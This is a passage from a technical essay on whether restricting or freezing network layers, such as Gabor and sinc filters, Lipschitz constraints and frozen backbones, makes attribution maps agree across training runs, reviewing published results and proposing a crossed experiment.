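Training adjusts the four parameters by gradient descent, so a 3×3 filter has four free numbers instead of nine, and an 11×11 filter has four instead of 121. *Learnable Gabor kernels in convolutional neural networks for seismic interpretation tasks* (2023) adds a fifth parameter that stretches the pattern, and *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) learns eight, including the filter's strength and the position of its centre. Eight parameters still restrict that network's 7×7 Gabor filters, which would otherwise have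 49 free numbers, though they would hardly restrict a 3×3 filter.

The restriction may remove little variation, because unrestricted filters often end up looking like Gabor functions. Alekseev and Bobe chose Gabor functions partly because most of AlexNet's learned first-layer filters resemble them. Chowers and Weiss, who found nearly identical energy profiles across seeds, also show that different ImageNet networks learn visibly similar first layers.

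The restriction also doesn't determine which stroke a network relies on in the earlier example of telling a 7 from a 1. One run can still learn stripes that match the top bar, and another the slanted stem, since both are valid Gabor patterns.

### The GaborNet test

Watson and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits. They built a network with one layer of 3×3 filters, max-pooling and a fully connected layer, and a second version, also called GaborNet, whose filters were constrained to be Gabor functions. They retrained both and compared their SHAP maps.

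| | Unconstrained filters | Gabor filters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over all training variations | 0.025 | 0 |
| Consistency when only the seed changes | 0.06 | 0 |
| Accuracy at guessing the run (all variations) | 98.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on digits | 98.35% ± 0.04 | 95.04% ± 0.28 |

Watson and colleagues suggest that Gabor filters pick up low-level features, which shift more easily when a model changes slightly. This doesn't explain why the two networks differ, because the unconstrained one also has a single convolutional layer and its features are just as low-level. It also conflicts with the later finding that runs agree most in their earliest layers.

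The drop from 0.025 to 0 means little because the unconstrained network already scored near the bottom of the scale. ResNet18, whose filters were also unconstrained, scored 0 too.

Still, the low starting score left plenty of room for improvement, and GaborNet's consistency score didn't rise. This rules out the strong claim that Gabor filters make training runs indistinguishable, but they may have a more modest benefit. GaborNet's maps might have correlated better across runs than the ordinary network's without raising separability-based consistency, which can be 0 even when two runs' maps are almost identical.

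The test also left most of the network free. Training still chose the Gabor parameters, and the fully connected layer was unrestricted. If pooling shrinks each 26×26 feature map to 13×13 and the result feeds the ten digit scores directly, each filter's output has 1,690 free weights in the fully connected layer, so cutting the filter's own nine weights to four parameters is a small change by comparison.

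Finally, GaborNet made three times as many errors as the other network, and its accuracy varied about eight times as much between runs. Its explanations may have differed partly because it had learned the task less well.

Gabor filters don't usually reduce accuracy this much. In Alekseev and Bobe's experiments, a Gabor first layer raised test accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs from 72.6% to 79.2% and lowered AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 56.7% to 56.0%. In *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression*, VGG-16 reached 93.1% accuracy with learned Gabor filters and 93.3% with ordinary 7×7 filters.

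A cleaner test would give every run the same fixed Gabor filters, match the accuracy of the two networks, and report a correlation alongside the consistency score. Suitable designs already exist. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses six fixed 5×5 filters at 30° intervals and loses only 0.62 percentage points of accuracy from a 99.09% baseline. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) fixes the angles but learns the other parameters. Nobody appears to have retrained either design to compare attribution maps.

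### Band-pass filters for sound and brain signals

Networks for sound or brain signals slide one-dimensional filters along a recording. A natural restriction is to make each one a band-pass filter, which lets through only the frequencies between a low cutoff $f_1$ and a high cutoff $f_2$. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, build it as the difference between two low-pass filters:

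$$g[n]=2f_2\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_2 n)-2f_1\,\mathrm{sinc}(2\pi f_1 n),\qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x)=\frac{\sin x}{x}.$$

Training adjusts only each filter's two cutoffs, so 80 filters of 100 samples each need 160 learned numbers instead of 8,000, and making the filters longer adds none. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, SincNet misidentified the speaker in 0.85% of cases, compared with 1.65% for an ordinary convolutional network. Its filters were also easier to interpret. Their combined response peaked around the pitch of the human voice and at two resonances of spoken vowels, while the ordinary filters showed no clear peaks at the resonances.

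Filters that are easy to interpret can still change between runs. Ravanelli and Bengio's cutoffs can start at random values. *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for EEG-BCI-based motor imagery classification* (2021) applies their method to electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and also starts the cutoffs at random values.

Filters of this kind depend heavily on their starting values. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, trained networks with 40 Gabor filters for sound, each with a learned centre frequency and bandwidth. The filters started out evenly spaced, spaced according to one of two scales based on human hearing (mel or bark), or placed at random. The table shows how far they moved during training, measured as a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical frequency responses and 1 for ones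 that don't overlap.

| Starting filters | Distance moved, detecting speech | F1 score, detecting speech | Distance moved, identifying birds | Accuracy, identifying birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The filters mostly stayed close to where they began, so the four starting points led to four different sets of filters. Anderson and colleagues blame the optimisation, since filters that had truly adapted to the task should have performed about equally well. Limiting each filter to two free parameters did not produce a single solution.

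If every run started from the mel scale, the final filters would probably match closely, but the match would come from the designer's choice of starting point rather than from the data. Anderson and colleagues also kept the seed fixed and compared filters, not attributions, so the effect on attributions across seeds remains unknown.

Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2021), in *EEGminer*, explain why sinc filters in particular are hard to train. An ideal band-pass filter passes everything inside its band and nothing outside it. Moving a cutoff slightly affects only the frequencies right at the edge, so the training signal says little about where the band should go. They use a filter with sloping sides instead:

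$$F(x)=e^{-(|x-\mu|/\alpha)^{\beta}},$$

where $x$ is the frequency, $\mu$ the centre of the band, $\alpha$ its width and $\beta$ the steepness of its sides. At $\beta=2$ the filter is a bell curve, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the ideal band-pass filter. Every filter starts as the same broad bell centred on 23 Hz, so the starting filters contain no randomness.

No published study appears to have measured how well attribution maps agree when a network with band-pass filters is retrained, but Ludwig and colleagues come closest. They recorded 761 people and trained a model to tell listening to music from resting. The model measures the signal that passes each filter and feeds the results to a linear classifier. It has 84 filter parameters (14 electrodes, two filters per electrode and three parameters per filter), plus 28 classifier weights and a constant. They trained it ten times, each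 time holding out different people, and report that the features were consistent across runs.

Ludwig and colleagues had less success with two other tasks, telling women from men and positive from negative emotions. They had difficulty averaging the most important features over the ten runs, so they showed only the run with the best validation score. Even the successful case doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because a linear classifier favours stability by itself and they did not compare the model's stability with that of an unconstrained network. They also examined filters and classifier weights, not attribution maps for individual recordings.

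Prescribing a filter's form doesn't guarantee that it does what its designer intended. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, describe a fault in their own network, whose 64 sinc filters were supposed to cover 2 to 100 Hz. The code divided by the sampling rate twice, so every filter passed only frequencies below about 0.73 Hz. In one dataset of people imagining movements, the filters reduced the share of signal power between 8 and 30 Hz, the range that matters most for the task, from 14% to 0.58%. Retraining with a new seed would repeat the fault, so agreement between runs would not have exposed it.

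### Motifs in DNA

In networks that read DNA, a first-layer filter scores short stretches of letters. A filter for the pattern TATA could give one point for each matching letter. Sliding it along GTATAC gives 0, 4 and 0, so it responds only where the pattern occurs. Real binding sites vary, so biologists describe them with a position weight matrix, which gives each of the four letters a score at each position. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) points out that first-layer filters learn patterns much like these matrices.

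A designer could therefore copy known patterns, called motifs, from a database into the first layer and freeze them. A filter ten letters long would go from 40 free weights to none, and every run would have the same first layer. The attributions could still vary between runs, because related proteins often bind nearly identical motifs. A large set of filters would contain near-duplicates, and training could divide the credit between them arbitrarily, as it did with the two equal pixels in the earlier example.

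Many researchers instead leave the filters free and look for motifs afterwards. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) does this by averaging the stretches of test DNA that activate a filter to at least half its maximum. The TF-MoDISco note warns that a single filter may not be very informative, because networks spread a pattern over many filters. Two training runs could spread the same motif differently, and their filters would then differ more than their predictions or attributions do.

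*WTKO-CNN* (2026) deals with the variation by training its network five times with different seeds. The network learns to distinguish the accessible DNA of normal mice from that of mice lacking a gene. Short sequences were extracted from the first-layer filters, and only those that recurred in several runs were kept. This discards unstable findings but does not make any single network more stable. As with band-pass filters, nobody appears to have measured whether fixed motifs make attribution maps agree more across seeds.

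### Limiting how sharply a network responds

A Lipschitz constraint restricts the whole network instead of the shape of its filters. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. With $L=1$, changing the image by a small amount can change the score by at most that amount, so no gradient is longer than 1. Designers can enforce this by preventing each layer from stretching differences between its inputs, since a chain of such layers can't stretch them either.

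The 1-Lipschitz constraint rules out some of the ways equally accurate networks can have different gradients. In the earlier example of two classifiers with the same labels and opposite slopes, the second needed a slope of 21 near the decision boundary, which a 1-Lipschitz network can't have. Dividing that classifier's output by 21 would satisfy the constraint, but its scores would then never exceed 0.05 in size, so training that rewards confident scores wouldn't produce it. The constraint doesn't guarantee agreement, though, because both solutions to the problem with two equal pixels have gradients shorter than 1.

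Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How good is your explanation?*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They split the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four parts. For every image, they compared the attribution map from the network not trained on it with the maps from the four that were. The distance $\delta$ between two maps was one minus the absolute value of their Spearman rank correlation. They computed two scores from these distances.

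Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses only the cases where both networks classify the image correctly, and turns the average distance into a score that is 1 for identical maps:

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}.$$

Relative consistency (ReCo) also uses the cases where one network is right and the other wrong. It measures how well a single threshold separates the distances between maps in these cases from the distances where both networks are right. A score of 1 means that maps are always closer when both networks are right, and 0 means that the distances don't separate the two cases at all. ReCo therefore penalises a method that gives the same map whatever the network predicts, which a plain measure of agreement would reward.

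| Method | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute value) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

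RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions differently. The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher with every method except Grad-CAM++, which did much worse on both measures. Both kinds of network had similar accuracy, at 78% give or take 4 points.

These gains can't all be credited to the constraint, because the two kinds of network had different designs. The 1-Lipschitz network had three convolutional layers, average pooling and a final linear layer, while ResNet-18 is far deeper. Woerl and colleagues later found that adding convolutional layers makes gradient maps noisier, so a shallow network might have scored better even without the constraint. Training the same three-layer network with and without the constraint would show how much of the gain it accounts for.

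Two of the ResNet-18 MeGe scores are below 0.5, which shouldn't be possible because the stated distance can't exceed 1. The ranking may still hold, but it would be unsafe to convert the scores into correlations. The networks also weren't all trained on the same images, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the seed.

### A fixed blur inside the network

A recent design puts a fixed filter in the middle of a network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blur each feature map with a fixed 3×3 Gaussian filter $G$, mix the blurred maps using learned weights $W$, and add the result to the original maps $A$:

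$$\text{output}=A+W(G*A).$$

They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and adversarial training with the blur. To calculate their main measure, relative output stability, they altered an image slightly without changing the predicted class, then divided the relative change in the attribution map by the change in the network's raw scores. Lower values mean more stable attributions. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps.

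| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

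The blur recovered some of the stability lost through adversarial training, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and ordinary networks were still the most stable by this measure on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues also added random noise to the images and measured how much of each map's structure remained. On this test, adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones, and the blurred networks did better still. In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the blurred networks the most comprehensible, 27% chose those from adversarial training alone and 15% chose those from ordinary training.

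All these measurements of stability compare maps from one trained network, so they don't show what happens when the network is retrained. Bhusal and colleagues' theory has the same scope. For a network with a single layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, they prove that

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert,$$

where $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. The same weights $w$ appear on both sides of the comparison. If $H$ is a straight line, the bound is zero and the map never changes with the image, but another run can still learn a different $w$ and so give a different map.

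The blur might make attributions more consistent across runs by averaging out differences between neighbouring positions. But the unblurred maps $A$ also pass directly to the next layer, and every learned weight before and after the blur can still vary.

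## Freezing trained layers: what becomes reproducible and what is only hidden

Freezing layers gives every run the same trained filters, though their shapes still come from training and not from the designer. If the head is simple enough, the attribution maps are then the same for every seed. The more those maps would have changed with a different set of trained filters, the less freezing solves.

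### One backbone, one linear head, one map

Let $\varphi$ be a frozen backbone and $w$ the weights of a linear head, so that the score is $f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)$. The gradient formula given earlier for a frozen backbone becomes

$$\nabla f(x)=J(x)^{\top}w,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$, which holds the slopes of the features with respect to the pixels, is the same in every run. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ only if the heads differ.

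Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Training the head means minimising

$$L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\varphi(x_i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures the error on the $N$ training images and is convex in $w$. The last term, the weight-decay penalty, makes the loss strictly convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two different settings of $w$ is always lower than the average of their losses. Two different settings therefore can't both be the best, because their midpoint would have a lower loss. There is one best head $w^*$, and training moves towards it whatever the seed.

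With identical heads the whole networks are identical, so any attribution method without its own sampling noise gives the same map every time. Real training stops slightly short of the minimum, but the penalty limits how much that matters. If two runs stop where the gradient of the loss has length at most $g$, their heads satisfy

$$\lVert w-w'\rVert\le\frac{2g}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and $g=0.0001$, the heads are at most 0.02 apart, and longer training brings them closer still.

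Without the penalty, if two backbone features are equal in every training photograph, the random start determines how the credit is split between them, as it did with the two equal pixels earlier. A very small penalty makes the split even, because among weights that add up to 1, $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is smallest when both are ½. Every run then gives the two features equal credit, so the map is reproducible, but the even split comes from the penalty, not from the photographs.

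### What breaks the guarantee

Even with a frozen backbone, attributions can differ between runs, most easily when the head is nonlinear. For example, suppose the backbone has one feature $z$, which is always 0 or 1 on the training images, and the correct score equals $z$. One run might learn the head $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and another $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5)$. Both fit every training image. On a new image with $z=0.4$, the first head has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, so the second run's gradient map is blank.

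Free layers above the frozen ones cause the same problem on a larger scale, as the speech experiments suggested.

Batch normalisation can change a backbone even when all its weights are frozen. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each unit's output and divides by a standard deviation. During training it also updates running averages of both for later use, and in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, freezing the weights does not stop these updates. By default, each new batch contributes a tenth of the running mean, so the last few dozen batches largely determine it, and their order depends on the seed. With 32 independent values per batch, the running mean has a random error of about 4% of the unit's standard deviation. This error is small, but it affects every normalised unit, and a small shift can be enough for a ReLU to switch a unit off. To stop the updates, the programmer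 has to put these layers into evaluation mode.

Finally, the runs may not have the same frozen values. For example, PyTorch's image library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet50, so two teams that report using "a frozen ResNet50" may have different backbones.

### Frozen and fine-tuned language models

The most direct test of freezing dates from 2024 and used a language model, not a convolutional network. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert trained CamemBERT, a French transformer, to tell opinion pieces from news reports. They used a dataset of 10,000 articles and kept 1,000 of them for testing.

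They compared two ways of adapting the pretrained model. In one, they fine-tuned all its weights for two passes through the data. In the other, they froze the transformer and trained only a classification head on its output for 20 passes. They ran each method with 200 seeds, which controlled the new layers' starting weights, the order of the articles and the dropout.

They then kept the 100 most accurate models of each kind, so that differences in quality could not explain differences in attributions. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of the 100 was not statistically significant. With 96% accuracy on 1,000 articles, a gap of about 1.2 percentage points could go undetected. They used LRP to give each word in an article a relevance score.

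Bogaert and Standaert asked whether explanations become more stable when training changes less information in the model, measured as the number of bits that fine-tuning can alter. Freezing reduces the number of trainable weights. Their other method, quantising the weights after training, stores each weight with fewer bits.

| Model | Average accuracy | Bits open to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.960 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
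| Fine-tuned, then quantised to 4 bits | 0.967 | 7.4 × 10⁷ |
| Frozen | 0.960 | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Frozen, then quantised to 4 bits | 0.952 | 2.4 × 10⁶ |

The study measured noise as the variance of a word's relevance across the 100 models, averaged over the words of a text. Freezing reduced this variance significantly at the same accuracy, while quantising did not reduce it. The number of adjustable bits doesn't predict stability, since the quantised frozen models had the fewest but their explanations tended to vary more than those of the ordinary frozen models.

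Bogaert and Standaert suggest that quantised models still use features too complex for word scores to capture. But the models had already diverged before quantisation, so a simpler explanation may be that rounding their weights did not remove the differences.

The convexity proof does not cover these frozen models, because the standard classification head for this family of transformers has a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation. This may be why some noise remained. The published noise measurements cover only one short and one long text.

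Freezing also changed which words mattered on average. In the short text, the frozen models gave more weight to the words for "policemen" and "rushed", while the fine-tuned models gave more to the closing phrase, "according to the journalists". Freezing therefore did more than remove noise, which would have left the average explanation unchanged.

A second measure supports the finding on noise. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, point out that a signal-to-noise ratio can miss changes in the order of the words. Suppose two networks score a text of four words:

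| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Same order of words | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Opposite order of words | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 2, 5, 2, 5 |

In both rows the average explanation is 3, 4, 3, 4 and every score is 1 away from it, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. But the networks agree on the order in the first row and disagree completely in the second. Bogaert and colleagues therefore correlate each model's explanation with the average of the others. These correlations are higher than those between pairs of models. If noise is independent between models, a correlation of 0.9 with the average corresponds to only about 0.81 between two models.

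The frozen models were also more stable by this measure. Bogaert and colleagues kept only each model's seven highest-scoring words from a 51-word text. Across the 100 frozen models, these included just ten different words, whereas across the fine-tuned models they included most of the words in the text.

Bogaert's doctoral thesis, *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (2025), repeats the comparison and again finds that freezing and quantising have markedly different effects. It adds tests in which the models are fully fine-tuned, with no layer frozen. In one, the models sorted ten-word sentences by whether they contained the name "John" or "James". All 100 selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical.

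In another version, a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For sentences of that class, the correlation with the average explanation fell to about 0.7. Fully trainable networks can therefore give stable explanations when the input contains one decisive clue. Much of the instability that freezing removes may come from tasks with many clues, where a fully trainable network can rely on different clues each time it is retrained.

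### The variance that a shared backbone hides

In Bogaert and Standaert's view, freezing is "hiding the sensitivity issue more than it is impacting it". With freezing, one pretrained model serves as the ground truth, although another pretraining run might have led to different explanations. Checking the alternatives would require repeating the pretraining many times, which usually takes too much computation.

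The law of total variance makes the objection precise. Let $S$ be the score of one pixel in one image, and imagine drawing a backbone $\varphi$ at random and then training a head on it. The variance of $S$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\varphi\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid\varphi)\big]}_{\text{within a backbone}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid\varphi]\big)}_{\text{between backbones}} .$$

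The first part is the average variation between heads trained on the same backbone. The second is the variation between the average scores of different backbones. Suppose there are four equally likely backbones, and two heads for each:

| Backbone | Score with first head | Score with second head | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
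| D | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The variance within each backbone is 1. The four averages have a mean of 5 and differ from it by 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the variance between backbones is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The total variance is 1 + 3 = 4, which matches a direct calculation from the eight scores.

One laboratory freezes backbone A, another freezes backbone B, and each retrains the head many times. Both measure a variance of 1, but the first concludes that the pixel hardly matters and the second that it matters a lot. By retraining heads, neither can detect the remaining variance of 3, which comes from differences between backbones. If the head's training objective were strictly convex, the measured variance would be 0, however large the variance between backbones.

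The hidden part need not be large, even if the backbones' features look very different. Suppose a second backbone's features are a rotation of the first's, $\varphi'(x)=Q\varphi(x)$. Rotating a list of weights doesn't change its length, so weight decay penalises $Qw$ exactly as much as $w$, and the best head for the second backbone is $w'=Qw^*$. The new map is

$$J'(x)^{\top}w'=J(x)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,w^*=J(x)^{\top}w^*,$$

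the same as before. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the difference between trained networks resembles a rotation, and a linear head would absorb that much of it. The differences that remain, such as the ones Mehrer and colleagues found in how networks arrange images of the same class, could still change the maps. Bogaert and Standaert are right that freezing can hide variance, but only measurement can establish how much it hides.

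The objection does not apply if the aim is to explain one deployed model, because its backbone is part of what is being explained and what another backbone would have done is irrelevant. A hospital that retrains only the head each year can compare this year's maps with last year's if it records exactly which weights it froze, how it scales the images and whether the batch-normalisation averages stayed fixed. If the supplier releases a new backbone, the variance that freezing hid reappears in the maps all at once, and the hospital needs a new audit.

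Bogaert and Standaert allow for something like this when they describe freezing as a possible separation of duties, but they add that it only makes sense if the frozen part can be explained by other means. The reply also doesn't help a researcher who is studying the tumour rather than the classifier, because to them the choice of backbone is as arbitrary as the choice of seed.

### Six frozen backbones looking at the same pictures

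An image study from April 2026 gives an idea of how large the hidden part can be. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, using 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. All six backbones were pretrained and frozen. Five had learned from labelled images. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet that learned without labels by matching altered views of the same image.

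On each backbone they trained ten heads with two hidden ReLU layers. The heads differed in their starting weights and training images, so the comparison measures slightly more than the effect of the seed. The table gives the average agreement between the ten versions of each network.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, overlap of top 5% of pixels | LIME, correlation | Similarity of the heads' internal features |
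|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The overlap is the number of pixels in both top groups divided by the number in at least one of them. The last column compares how the heads' final hidden layers arrange the pictures relative to one another.

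These heads are nonlinear, so their Grad-CAM maps could have differed, but four of the six backbones gave almost identical maps across all ten versions. Much of this agreement probably comes from the frozen layers, because the versions shared the feature maps that Grad-CAM adds up, and the head only determined their weights. If the strongest feature maps cover the same part of the picture, even very different weights give similar Grad-CAM maps. VGG16 fits this explanation, since its heads had the least similar internal features (0.64) but its Grad-CAM maps agreed at 0.99.

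LIME uses only the network's outputs, and its agreement was lower for those four backbones, at 0.83 to 0.88. Some of that gap may come from noise in LIME's sampling. Re Depaolini and Hasson also pruned the last convolutional layer separately for each head, removing feature maps when this improved the predictions, so the ten versions were not quite identical below the head. This may explain some of the disagreement in DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3.

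Maps from different backbones agreed much less. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps for each backbone, which removes most of the variation due to the head, and then compared the averages. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were mostly moderate, and the two VGG networks gave different maps from the other four. With LIME, the correlations were generally low. A third method masks small squares of the picture and records the change in the predicted rating. Its correlations were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19. For this method, though, the maps came from a single head per backbone.

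In the variance formula, the within-backbone term was small and the between-backbone term was large. A researcher who had tried only Barlow Twins would have seen a correlation of 0.99 and no sign of the disagreement between backbones. However, these backbones differ in design, and one differs in its training method, so the study doesn't show how much two copies of the same backbone trained from different seeds would disagree, though they would probably disagree less.

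The VGG networks also show that a reproducible map can highlight the wrong features. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict one by tracking the other. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured the correlation between each network's predictions and the authenticity ratings after removing what both shared with quality. It was between 0.15 and 0.24 for four of the backbones, but only 0.01 for VGG16 and 0.03 for VGG19. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, but they apparently highlighted features related to image quality rather than authenticity.

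### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing

Unfreezing a backbone is another way to find out what freezing it hides. Elangovan and Ting (2026) did this in *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, using networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They found that the attribution maps still pointed to roughly the same parts of the chest, but the highlighted areas changed more in some networks than in others.

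A second paper by Elangovan and Ting, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives detailed figures. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the final layer for ten passes through the data, with the backbone frozen. They then unfroze everything except the batch-normalisation layers and trained for ten more passes. They compared the maps from pass 8 with those from pass 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes could not explain the changes.

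To measure overlap, they scaled each map to between 0 and 1, marked every position above 0.2, and divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in at least one. LayerCAM, one of their two methods, is related to Grad-CAM and weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
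| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Elangovan and Ting stress that, when stability is measured by overlap, the most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. They conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and attribution method. They also call ResNet50V2 unstable under both methods, but when stability is measured by correlation, it was the most stable of the three networks under both.

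The overlaps may also make the maps look more similar than they are. A threshold of 0.2 can mark most of the image, and two unrelated masks that each covered seven-eighths of it would have an overlap of about 0.78. The correlations, between 0.22 and 0.51, suggest that the maps changed considerably.

So the map from a frozen backbone may differ from the one the same network gives once all its layers can adapt to the X-rays. Each network was apparently trained only once, so the paper compares two stages of training rather than different seeds. Without a similar comparison between two late passes, it is unclear how much of the change came from unfreezing rather than ordinary drift. The paper also gives conflicting AUROCs for the three networks before unfreezing, 0.971 to 0.974 in the main text and 0.969 to 0.995 in an appendix, so we can't tell how much they improved between the two stages.

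### Retraining one stage and fixing the other

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) separates the two sources of variation more cleanly, though it uses medical records instead of images and ranks concepts instead of scoring pixels. The study began with a frozen network that uses 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

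Their explanation method has two trained stages. The first learns a dictionary of 1,280 concepts from the network's internal values. Each concept combines a few measurements over certain periods, such as raised lactate with a drug that raises blood pressure. The second stage, the selector, ranks the concepts for each patient by how much they drive the prediction.

| What changed between runs | Measure | Agreement | Chance |
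|---|---|---|---|
| Selector only | Rank correlation of concept scores | 0.87 | 0 |
| Selector only | Overlap of the top 64 concepts | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Dictionary and selector | Recovery of the other run's top 64 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Backbone, dictionary and selector | Recovery of the other run's top 64 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.06 |

With the dictionary fixed, two selectors shared about 53 of their top 64 concepts. The recovery score measures how well one run's ranking finds the concepts the other run ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. It differs from the first two measures, so the fall from 0.87 to 0.40 does not show how much variation the dictionary adds.

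The last two rows use the same measure, so they can be compared. Changing the backbone as well reduced the agreement from 0.40 to between 0.09 and 0.16, which is not far above chance. The 0.16 came from a backbone that had the same design as the original but was pretrained first, so a difference in training alone changed most of the ranking.

The concepts were much more reproducible than their importance. Yeo and colleagues matched the concepts of two dictionaries and counted how often a matched pair shared at least two of their three main measurements. This happened in 77% of cases when the backbone stayed the same and in 78–88% when it changed. Different backbones contained similar components but gave them different importance. If convolutional networks behave the same way, their attributions could differ between runs even when their filters are alike, as the whole-function account predicts.

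### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies freezes a convolutional network one layer at a time and measures how well the maps agree across seeds. A crossed design, which combines each of several backbones with several heads, would do this. Re Depaolini and Hasson come closest, with ten heads for each of six backbones, but their backbones differ in more than the seed.

The researchers would first train ten copies of one network, each from a different seed. For each copy, they would freeze the first layer, reset all the later layers to new random values and retrain them ten times. They would then repeat this, freezing one more layer each time. Resetting the later layers is essential because runs that share starting weights look more alike for that reason alone. The batch-normalisation averages in the frozen layers would have to stay fixed, and the networks would need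 similar accuracy at every freezing depth.

At each depth, let $W$ be the variance of a pixel's score among the $h$ runs that share a frozen copy, averaged over the copies, and let $V$ be the variance of the copies' average scores. An average over $h$ runs still contains $1/h$ of the noise from the retrained layers, so the variance due to the frozen part is

$$B=V-\frac{W}{h}.$$

If $W=1$, $V=3.1$ and $h=10$, then $B=3$. Adding up $W$ and $B$ over all the pixels gives the figures for a whole map.

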